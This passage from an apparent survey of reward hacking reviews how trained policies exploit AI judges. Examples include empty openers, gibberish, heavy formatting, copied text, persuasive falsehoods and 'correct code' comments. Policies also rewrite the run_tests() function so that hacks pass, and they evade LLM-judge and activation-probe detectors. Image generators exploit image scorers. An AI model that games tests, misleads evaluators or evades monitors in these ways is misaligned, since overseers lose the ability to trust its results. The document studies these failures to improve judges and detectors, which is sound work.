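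Zhao and colleagues had more success retraining the judge on examples of the exploit. They started with 160,000 graded responses released by other researchers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence as wrong. Then they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples. The retrained judges rejected almost all of the ten test strings, none of which appeared in the added sentences. The smaller retrained judge also agreed slightly better with human graders than the 72-billion-parameter model.

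However, most of this improvement seems to come from the original data. Fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 responses alone, which produced Multi-sub RM, had already reduced its rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added sentences helped most on the general reasoning benchmark, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The tests of the repaired judges also used a fixed list of strings, whereas a policy in training could come up with others, which are not hard to find. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar in meaning to the known openers and found that "mental process" fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of arithmetic questions. Their added examples do not cover phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, and they suggest studying these.

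### Symbols and gibberish

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, which led their policy to write single characters and gibberish, was better than the original judge by the usual measures. On answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. But the best version of the policy trained with it averaged 55.6% on the mathematics benchmarks, 1.7 points below the policy trained with the original judge. With a second set of training problems, using the fine-tuned judge lowered performance from 58.7% to 55.5%.

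In static probes, the fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of answers that began with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. On average, it accepted gibberish about half as often as the original judge, which accepted 20.8% of it. The policy nevertheless learned to write gibberish for the fine-tuned judge, so anyone relying on the probes alone would have picked the wrong judge as the one more vulnerable to gibberish.

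xVerify, a family of models trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was much harder to exploit. The version with 3 billion parameters accepted about 1% or less of the answers in each of six kinds of probe. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout, and performance did not collapse.

They offer two explanations. A misleading response has more opportunity to steer a judge that reasons in writing, and training on verdicts alone may teach a judge to ignore irrelevant wording. The results of Zhao and colleagues favour the second, because their general-purpose judges also gave verdicts without reasoning first, and several still accepted most of the empty answers. The most robust judges were fine-tuned on graded responses to return a plain yes or no.

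Few documented training runs end in gibberish. The policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run wrote readable phrases. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy without planted patterns against the same fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues' policy had exploited. They saw no exploitation, with only 5 of 76,800 responses matching any of their 14 patterns. But this run ended well before the point where the reward surged in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues' policy was also larger and started as a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions and may produce strange outputs more often.

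Researchers know some other crude exploits mainly from probes. One is prompt injection, where the answer contains instructions to the judge. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 35.2% of such answers, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted none.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Researchers knew before these experiments that judges can favour certain styles. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes several early cases. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the policy learned to write longer answers of lower quality. That year, Sharma and colleagues found more sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them) in a model trained to be helpful. Reward models can inherit such biases from people, who often approve wordy, confident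 or flattering answers when they are short of time.

These biases persist, but they can be hard to tell apart. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that in practice, policies often exploit several at once, and subtly. For example, longer answers tend to have more headings and may also sound more confident.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a recent case of this kind, also discovered by accident, in a comparison of 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixes of reward. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted on a separate test, SimpleQA, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Su considers a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions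 at the end of training a cleaner measurement. On that sample, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, although only 6.7% contained the correct one.

The policy had changed its style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section called "Key context", compared with at most 13%. Across five gradings of the same responses, the share GPT-4o accepted varied by only about one percentage point, so the policy had found a consistent bias and had not just benefited from random mistakes.

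To separate style from content, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their meaning. GPT-4o then accepted 17.3% of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers, up from 5.3%. This suggests that formatting alone had a substantial effect, although the rewriting may also have corrected a few answers. The rate was still far below 31.3%, so the invented context probably helped too.

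Su then replaced the judge's long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and saw no hacking in many later runs. Because the original prompt had led to hacking in only one of 16 runs, it is hard to know how much the new one helped.

### Copying and padding

In Su's experiment, the judge often accepted wrong answers. A policy can also exploit a judge whose individual verdicts are mostly right but cover only part of what makes an answer good.

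Many search engines and assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer based on them. To discourage unsupported claims, developers can have a small checker model judge whether the passages support each sentence of the answer, and use the share of supported sentences as the reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that a policy can raise this reward by copying the passages.

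Before training, the sentences that their main policy, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied. The reward can be written as

reward = a + p(c − a)

where a is the share of the policy's own sentences that the passages support, c is the same share for copied sentences, and p is the proportion of sentences that are copied. Suppose a is 80% and c is 95%. If the policy goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying all of them, the reward rises from 0.86 to 0.95, although its own writing has not become any more reliable.

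Pham and colleagues trained the policy on this reward with plain GRPO and with two common precautions, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy to favour the higher-reward answer in each pair. The results below are for ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. A sentence is vacuous if the checker would accept it on the basis of the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The correct-answer score measures how well the answers matched known correct ones.

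| Training | Reward | Correct-answer score | Words per answer | Text copied | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

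With plain GRPO, the policy copied most of its text and cut its answers to about 14 words. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the penalty for copying, the policy declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. The reward rose in every case, and the correct-answer score fell.

A more accurate checker would not have prevented this, because the mistake was to treat support as the only measure of a good answer. Copied sentences are better supported. In a related dataset, human annotators found only 1.9% of them unsupported, compared with 12.2% of a model's own sentences.

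GRPO made matters worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated that it would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the vacuous ones, compared with 75.5% of the sentences that the policy had written itself and supported properly.

Pham and colleagues therefore changed what the reward measures but kept the same checker. A sentence now earned credit only if it was supported, not copied and not vacuous, and the algorithm compared it with all the other sentences written for the same question. They tested four models on five collections of questions. According to evaluators not used in training, the typical error rate for the policies' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. However, two language models that compared whole answers rated the new policies only about as highly as the untrained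 ones.

Counting supported claims can push a policy towards longer answers instead. The main term in FactGRPO, a reward for factual accuracy, counts every supported claim, and the relevance term contributes little. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that the reward rose as the policy added supported but irrelevant claims, both in the original run and in a repeat. The policy's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell sharply. A developer who looks only for long answers could miss the problem in Pham and colleagues' policy, which wrote less.

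### Persuasive falsehoods

The most fluent exploits are wrong answers that look right. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) counted them during training on PopQA, a set of factual questions. With a Qwen3.5 model as the judge, a Qwen policy replaced its original answer with a wrong one that the judge accepted on 19.4% of training questions, and a Llama policy did so on 9.7%. Some of the original answers may also have been wrong, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy the policies lost.

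Making the judge stricter reduced the problem but led the policies to withhold many correct answers. At the strictest setting, the two rates fell to 0.8 and 0.5, but on new questions the Qwen policy withheld a correct answer it could have given 23.3 times in every 100, and the Llama policy 41.4 times. A stricter threshold gives the judge no new information about which answers are correct, so the judge also rejects many correct ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, policies also produced more elaborate falsehoods, including refusals that cite an invented rule.

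Wen and colleagues tested whether training of this kind also makes a policy better at misleading people. For each question about a long story, their policy, based on Llama 2, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a general model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, or from a model trained on people's assessments of similar arguments. After training, 35 people judged the policy's answers, with three minutes for each question.

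With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues also found that, on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. With the other reward model, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The evaluators reported invented or selectively chosen evidence, arguments that were consistent but untrue, and subtle errors of reasoning.

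Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, question how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the study's code cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the examples to lack the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often face the same limits.

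Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of reward hacking. When they used the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The shortened stories explain why the policy failed to improve, but probably not all of the original effect. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or the training with the second reward model. The increase in wrong answers that people accepted still stands as a measurement, but it comes from a setup in which neither the policy nor its judge could usually identify the correct answer.

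Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming, where the reward depended on passing two simple tests. Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness improved little. The policy wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. Shortened text may have contributed here too. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete, and that a 384-token output limit may have encouraged the policy to write dense code.

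## What policies learn to write for judges of code

Developers who train a policy to write code often need no judge, because a computer can run the program and compare its output with the right answer. But tests seldom show whether another programmer could read the code, whether it exposes a password, or whether it does what the user had in mind. Many projects also have too few tests, or tests that take too long to run. Developers fill these gaps with AI judges that read the code. In *DevBench* (2026), a judge rates how well a piece of code fits its surroundings and how much it helps the programmer. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 but differed widely from them in 50 of 450 cases. Judges also guide agents through multi-step tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes judges that rank candidate fixes, select tools and decide when an agent should stop or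 ask a person for review.

A judge can also serve as a detector. In this setup, tests supply the reward, and the judge lowers it when it finds cheating. Most of the evidence from training runs concerns this setup.

### Cheating the tests and fooling the reader

A policy can cheat on tests without fooling any model. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during training, some agents assigned to repair software copied the finished repair from the project's stored history, and others copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. The developers deleted these files and protected the tests. They did not need a better judge, because the fault lay in the training environment.

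A judge that accepts a wrong program because a comment calls it correct has misread the program, and fixing the environment does not prevent this. When a judge is used to detect cheating on the tests, flaws in the environment and errors by the judge both matter, because the policy earns the most reward by cheating in a way that the judge misses.

### What sways a judge that reads code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges react to features that don't affect what a program does in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, and removed all comments. Then they made one change at a time, such as adding the comment "correct code" or replacing the variable names with 24 random letters. The judges reasoned step by step before deciding whether each program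 was correct. The table shows how often they accepted the incorrect Python programs.

| Judge | Unchanged | "Correct code" | Comment implying an expert author | Comment implying a beginner | Random variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 39.2% | 29.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 18.7% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
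| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 16.5% | 15.1% | 18.1% |

The comment that simply called the code correct had the largest effect, and claims of expertise had little. Comments that described the wrong task made judges stricter, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but Gemini accepted 53% of the incorrect programs when eight were added. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini to write test cases before judging, the "correct code" comment raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but its overall accuracy on unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

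The comment also made judges accept more correct programs. Without it, the four judges accepted correct Python programs 33 to 48 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. With it, the gap was 40 to 48 points. The comment made the judges more lenient, but not much worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. A policy that learned to add it everywhere would get higher scores for the same code, but correct programs would still score higher than incorrect ones.

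These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and the effect may depend on the task. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites a study of eight models in which comments arguing that code was safe had no significant overall effect on whether the models found its flaws. Removing comments before judging can also make judges less accurate. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 judges and found that they did better when they saw the whole response, including its comments and reasoning.

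Code that nobody has altered can still mislead a judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program library with passwords written into the code and error handling that silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. In another case, a service never released the memory it used and would eventually have crashed under load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness because the code looked tidy and conventional, but an expert gave it 1.

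Judges are sometimes too harsh. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make them criticise correct code more. In *Bias in the Loop*, a distracting addition to the prompt reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. A policy can't exploit this sensitivity to wording directly, because it can't edit the judge's instructions, but a developer who changes a few words may get quite a different reward.

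### Fitting a judge's wording

Published experiments that train a policy directly on a judge's rating of code are scarce. Wahi reports a related case from a system of self-improving agents, in which one model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score best with a judge. The judge's errors steer this search much as they would steer reinforcement learning, although no model's parameters change. In one task, the agent had to find faults in contracts and explain them, and the judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain legal terms, and the rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults.

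The task involved contracts, but Wahi ran a similar loop to improve a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the judge did equally well on the original 15 in both tests, it matched the reference on only about 41% of the other 39.

Senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings supplied the reference ratings for the other 39, so that model's errors may account for some of the disagreement. Still, a developer who checked the judge only on its tuning examples would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

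### Training with a detector

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested detectors in an environment with a deliberate loophole. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote solutions to 992 medium and hard programming problems, about 20% of which it could initially solve. It earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the policy wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one.

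Nobody told the policy about the loophole or showed it examples. Each setting had ten runs of 400 GRPO steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. A run counted as hacked if answers that exploited the loophole came to outnumber correct ones, or if the policy's answers became almost entirely wrong. Without a detector, all ten runs were hacked. Some of the policy's replacement tests did nothing, others printed results without checking them, and others tested only the simple examples given in the problem.

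The researchers tried two realistic detectors. One was a language-model judge, Qwen3-235B, which read the problem and the answer and rated the signs of cheating from 0 to 10. The researchers described cheating to it in general terms, without revealing the loophole, and told it not to trust the policy's comments or explanations. In a test before training, it caught 67% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the other answers. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained the probe on examples of deception from other tasks. When either detector flagged an answer, the policy lost 3 points.

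Policies still hacked in most runs. Those trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. Both were much worse at programming than policies trained without the loophole.

An earlier, smaller version of the experiment, with three runs per setting and 200 steps, had given more encouraging results. It included a perfect detector, which used the real tests to identify cheating. When the researchers penalised the answers it flagged, hacking stayed close to zero. When they instead discarded those answers from training, a method called screening, 0.9% of the final policy's answers were hacks. With either method, the policy became at least as good at programming as one trained without the loophole.

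The realistic detectors in that version did better with penalties than with screening. A probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating prevented hacking in all three runs with penalties, but in only two of three with screening. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, penalties gave some protection, while two of the three runs with screening were hacked. In one of these, the policy's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The judge eventually flagged nearly everything, so the policy learned mostly from the few hacks that the judge missed.

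### Why random errors did less harm

To separate a detector's accuracy from its weaknesses, Wong and colleagues also made detectors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. These detectors were 90% or 70% accurate, but their errors had no pattern a policy could learn. They controlled hacking at least as well as the probe and the judge, even when those two had been equally or more accurate before training.

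The rewards help explain this. With the 90% accurate detector, a successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.8. Around the time hacking usually began, the policy was solving about 35% of the problems. An honest attempt therefore earned an average of

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honest work paid better. But if a real detector consistently misses hacks written in a certain style, a policy that adopts the style can earn the full 3.5 points each time.

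The same calculation gives 0.8 for an honest attempt when the policy solves only 20% of the problems, so hacking earns just as much reward. Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. On a set where the policy initially solved 49%, it hacked in six of ten runs without a detector, compared with all ten on the hard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect of difficulty with empty answers.

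### What the policies learned to write

Policies trained with the judge increasingly added signs of honest work to their hacks. An explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% in runs without a detector. Labelled printouts of test cases appeared in 21%, compared with 5%, and a few hacks printed "All tests passed!" The judge caught hacks with these features slightly less often, despite the warning in its instructions.

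However, the correlation between any one feature and the judge's errors was very weak, at around −0.03. Some of the change may have had nothing to do with the judge, because policies trained without the loophole also added explanations to 16% of their answers. Introductions before the code also became more common, although the judge was better at catching hacks that had them. The share of comments in the code was more strongly linked to missed hacks, but it did not increase. The policies clearly got past the judge, but it is less certain that the explanations fooled it.

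Policies trained with the probe first used hacks it had missed from the beginning. Later, their activations changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's activations. To see whether better training data would prevent this, Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs, using a somewhat easier set of problems. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, they saw no hacking and no such change in activations. In seven new runs, the new probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe.

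Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which judge would hold up. GLM 5.1 and the less capable Qwen3-235B both caught 67% of hacks in the initial test, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before judging helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

### Penalties, screening and detectors that held

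Small or infrequent penalties did not stop Wong and colleagues' policies from hacking. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking but also increased the incentive to evade the detector. In the most extreme setting, the penalty depended on the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, and 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Screening prevented the shift in activations, but policies could still use hacks that the probe missed. When the detector was the judge instead of the probe, screening had no advantage over penalties.

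The researchers then combined easier problems and more sensitive detectors with either a more capable judge or screening by a probe. On two writing tasks, these combinations worked better than the original detectors in most cases. In a medical chat task, agreement with patients' wrong guesses fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the same level as in training without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge reduced the rate of heavily invented answers by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

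*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a detector that reads internal activations. The policy, Qwen3-8B, could edit both its solution and the test file, and its prompt told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". After ordinary GRPO training, GPT-5.4 judged 82–91% of passing solutions to be cheats. With large penalties based on the detector, this share fell to 1–5%, while honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%.

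Several differences could explain why this detector kept working. It had learned from many examples of the same kind of cheating, including failed attempts. The penalties were also 2 or 10 times the reward for passing, so a detected cheat scored well below an honest failure. When the researchers reduced the maximum penalty to half the reward, 81% of passing solutions were still cheats. The main runs lasted only 120 steps, although the detector continued to work in some runs of up to 360.

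A detector that looked only at words did much worse. At the start, it rated a cheat as more suspicious than an honest solution 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96), but by step 240 it did so only 14% of the time. The policy had mostly stopped writing comments in its cheats, and 46% of its passing solutions were cheats again. The activation-based detector, which was not part of that run's reward, still flagged 96% of these cheats. A detector that examined the structure of the code and the values written into it also remained effective for 240 steps, with cheats making up 1.2% of passing solutions.

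## What image generators learn to draw for image judges

A 512 by 512 pixel image contains 786,432 colour values, and a generator can change each of them slightly. It can therefore raise a judge's score by spreading a faint texture over the whole image, a method with no close counterpart in text or code. It can also make obvious changes, such as stronger colours, an empty background or an unrequested face.

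Most generators in this research are diffusion models or closely related flow models. They start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps until a picture remains. The generator Janus-Pro instead produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

### How image judges score a picture

HPS and PickScore, two widely used preference scorers, build on CLIP. CLIP converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the picture and caption match. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, also uses CLIP but ignores the prompt. It applies a linear formula, fitted to 176,000 human ratings, to CLIP's numbers for the picture.

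Judges based on object detectors find the objects in a picture and then apply a rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained a generator on GenEval, a test of this kind. Their reward for counting is

1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the image scores 0.75. The score doesn't measure the background, the lighting or how many legs each giraffe has.

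Black and colleagues had a vision-language model, LLaVA, describe each picture, and rewarded similarity between the description and the prompt. Other judges of this type use the probability the model gives to a particular answer, such as "yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt.

### Training on gradients or on scores alone

Reinforcement learning needs only the judge's score. Black and colleagues developed DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to flow models, which normally produce the same picture from the same starting noise. To vary the pictures, the method adds fresh noise at each step.

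If the judge is a neural network, developers can also calculate the gradient of its score, which is how much the score would change with a slight change in each pixel. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed this gradient back through the last steps of image generation to update the generator's parameters. Their method, DRaFT, raised scores from the LAION predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO did.

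The gradient should also make fine patterns much easier to find. Suppose a tiny change in any colour value moves the score up or down by one millionth. Changing every value in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.0009, because the effects mostly cancel out, while changing every value in the direction of the gradient raises it by about 0.79. Reinforcement learning can reinforce such a pattern only after the generator has drawn something like it by chance. A real generator can't set each pixel independently, so the gradient helps it less than in this example.

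### Fine textures

Some reported cases fit this expectation. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) tested ReFL, an earlier gradient method. Scores from the judge, ImageReward, rose quickly, but the generator learned to draw over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise. Clark and colleagues deliberately attacked an image classifier by training a generator to draw mice, bears and dogs that the classifier would label as cats. The generator gave the animals cat-like textures and left their shapes mostly unchanged, which shows how a gradient can lead to a texture that a model misclassifies.

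Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this kind of reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture mislead a classifier. They defined sharpness as how far a judge's score could fall after a small change to the picture. While they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, higher sharpness went with lower scores from two other judges (correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward), but sharpness and these scores could simply have both changed as training went on. Their remedy provides better evidence of a link. They rewarded the generator for the lowest score among slightly altered versions of each picture, so that a pattern that depended on exact pixel values no longer raised the reward. Combined with a similar change to the generator's parameters, this raised the other judges' scores as well as the HPS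 score.

However, texture artifacts can also appear without gradients. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a study that traced them to the random noise that methods like Flow-GRPO add as the generator draws. Some of this noise remains in the finished picture, and a judge may mistake it for "texture detail". The training method then supplies the pattern, so the generator doesn't have to discover it.

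*Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns, and attributes them to applying the same reward at many successive drawing steps. There is strong evidence that gradient training is faster, but the evidence that it is especially prone to fine textures comes mostly from separate examples with different generators and judges. A fair test would train the same generator on the same judge by both methods and compare the pictures at equal scores.

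### Videos that stop moving

Gradient training can exploit a video judge within a few dozen steps. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that scores a video in the generator's compressed internal format, before a decoder turns it into frames. This saves computing time but gives the gradient a very short path from the judge to the generator. The videos began to blur around step 15, had grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

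In another run, the researchers also kept training the generator on real videos, which slowed the decline. Over 1,000 steps, the judge's score rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a separate measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Subject consistency improved slightly, probably because a subject that hardly moves is easy to keep consistent.

Even before training, the judge wrongly scored generated videos above real ones, with averages of 0.67 and 0.55. By step 1,000, the averages were 0.78 and 0.54. The videos may not always decline in the same way, since another result in the paper shows almost no loss of motion but a larger loss of image quality with a fixed judge at step 500. Su and colleagues also tried updating the judge during training.

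### One generator and four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different judges by training Janus-Pro with each of four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a combination of the two, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They used GRPO-style training for about 3,000 steps and tracked how several other judges rated the pictures.

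Each reward mainly improved scores from judges of the same kind. Training with the detector or ORM lowered preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. Training with HPS raised aesthetic scores, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in gradient training. After 400 steps with CLIP as the only judge, CLIP's score rose by 7.3%, while two preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

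In Janus-Pro's pictures, the HPS reward led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. The combined reward gave steadier results, but the colours were still too strong.

With all four rewards, the generator also drew distorted objects. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with the head of a bear.

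### Why judges overlook distorted objects

Hong and colleagues then tested whether judges detect such distortions. They collected 202 pairs, each with a clean and a distorted picture for the same prompt, and compared the judges' scores. The last column counts a tie as half a correct choice.

| Judge | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Distorted picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
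| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language model) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| New artifact judge | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Judges with similar accuracy can make different errors. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in most pairs, but usually favoured the clean one when the scores differed. Training on such judges does little to encourage or discourage distorted objects. The aesthetic predictor favoured the distorted picture in 58% of pairs, so training on it could encourage distortions.

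The new artifact judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to improve its prompt automatically, without retraining the model. The final prompt is a question about irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, with an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The 80% may somewhat overstate how well this judge performs, because the researchers had adapted its prompt to pictures of this type.

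Next, they added the artifact judge to each training reward. GPT-4o rated the realism of the resulting pictures on a separate set of prompts.

| Training reward | 1B model, without artifact judge | 1B model, with it | 7B model, without artifact judge | 7B model, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
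| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| Four judges combined | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

The artifact judge improved realism in all ten comparisons. Aesthetic scores often fell, partly because the colours became less intense. The artifact judge is also frozen, so in longer training a generator might learn distortions that the judge misses.

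The table also gives mixed evidence that training taught the generator to distort objects. On the smaller model, realism rose with every reward, including HPS. On the larger one, it fell with HPS and the detector but rose with the other rewards. Hong and colleagues also found that training on the original rewards didn't meaningfully raise the artifact judge's score. They have good evidence that these judges fail to remove distortions, but weaker evidence that generators learn distortions because the judges reward them.

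### Colours, styles and uninvited details

Training on HPS leads to over-saturated colours, the best-documented exploit of an image judge. Clark and colleagues found that gradient training on HPS produced more colourful and less photorealistic pictures. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that during score-only training of a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, HPS scores kept rising, but picture quality began to collapse around step 160 and the colours became severely over-saturated. *E-GRPO* (2026) reports the same tendency and uses CLIP as a second judge to counter it.

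*Pref-GRPO* partly attributes reward hacking to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. If four of eight pictures score 0.301 and the other four score 0.300, their advantages are 0.94 and −0.94, the same as if the judge had accepted the first four and rejected the rest, even though the difference in scores may mean nothing. HPS gives especially similar scores to pictures for the same prompt. UnifiedReward's scores vary more, and reward hacking appeared later with that judge.

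Other generators add things the prompt didn't mention. In *E-GRPO*, prompts about a sleeping jellyfish or alien plants sometimes produced human faces or figures, even with CLIP as a second judge. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also shows unrequested people, as well as a drift towards animation, after 780 steps of training with a version of Flow-GRPO. These examples are selected pictures, so they don't show how often the errors occur.

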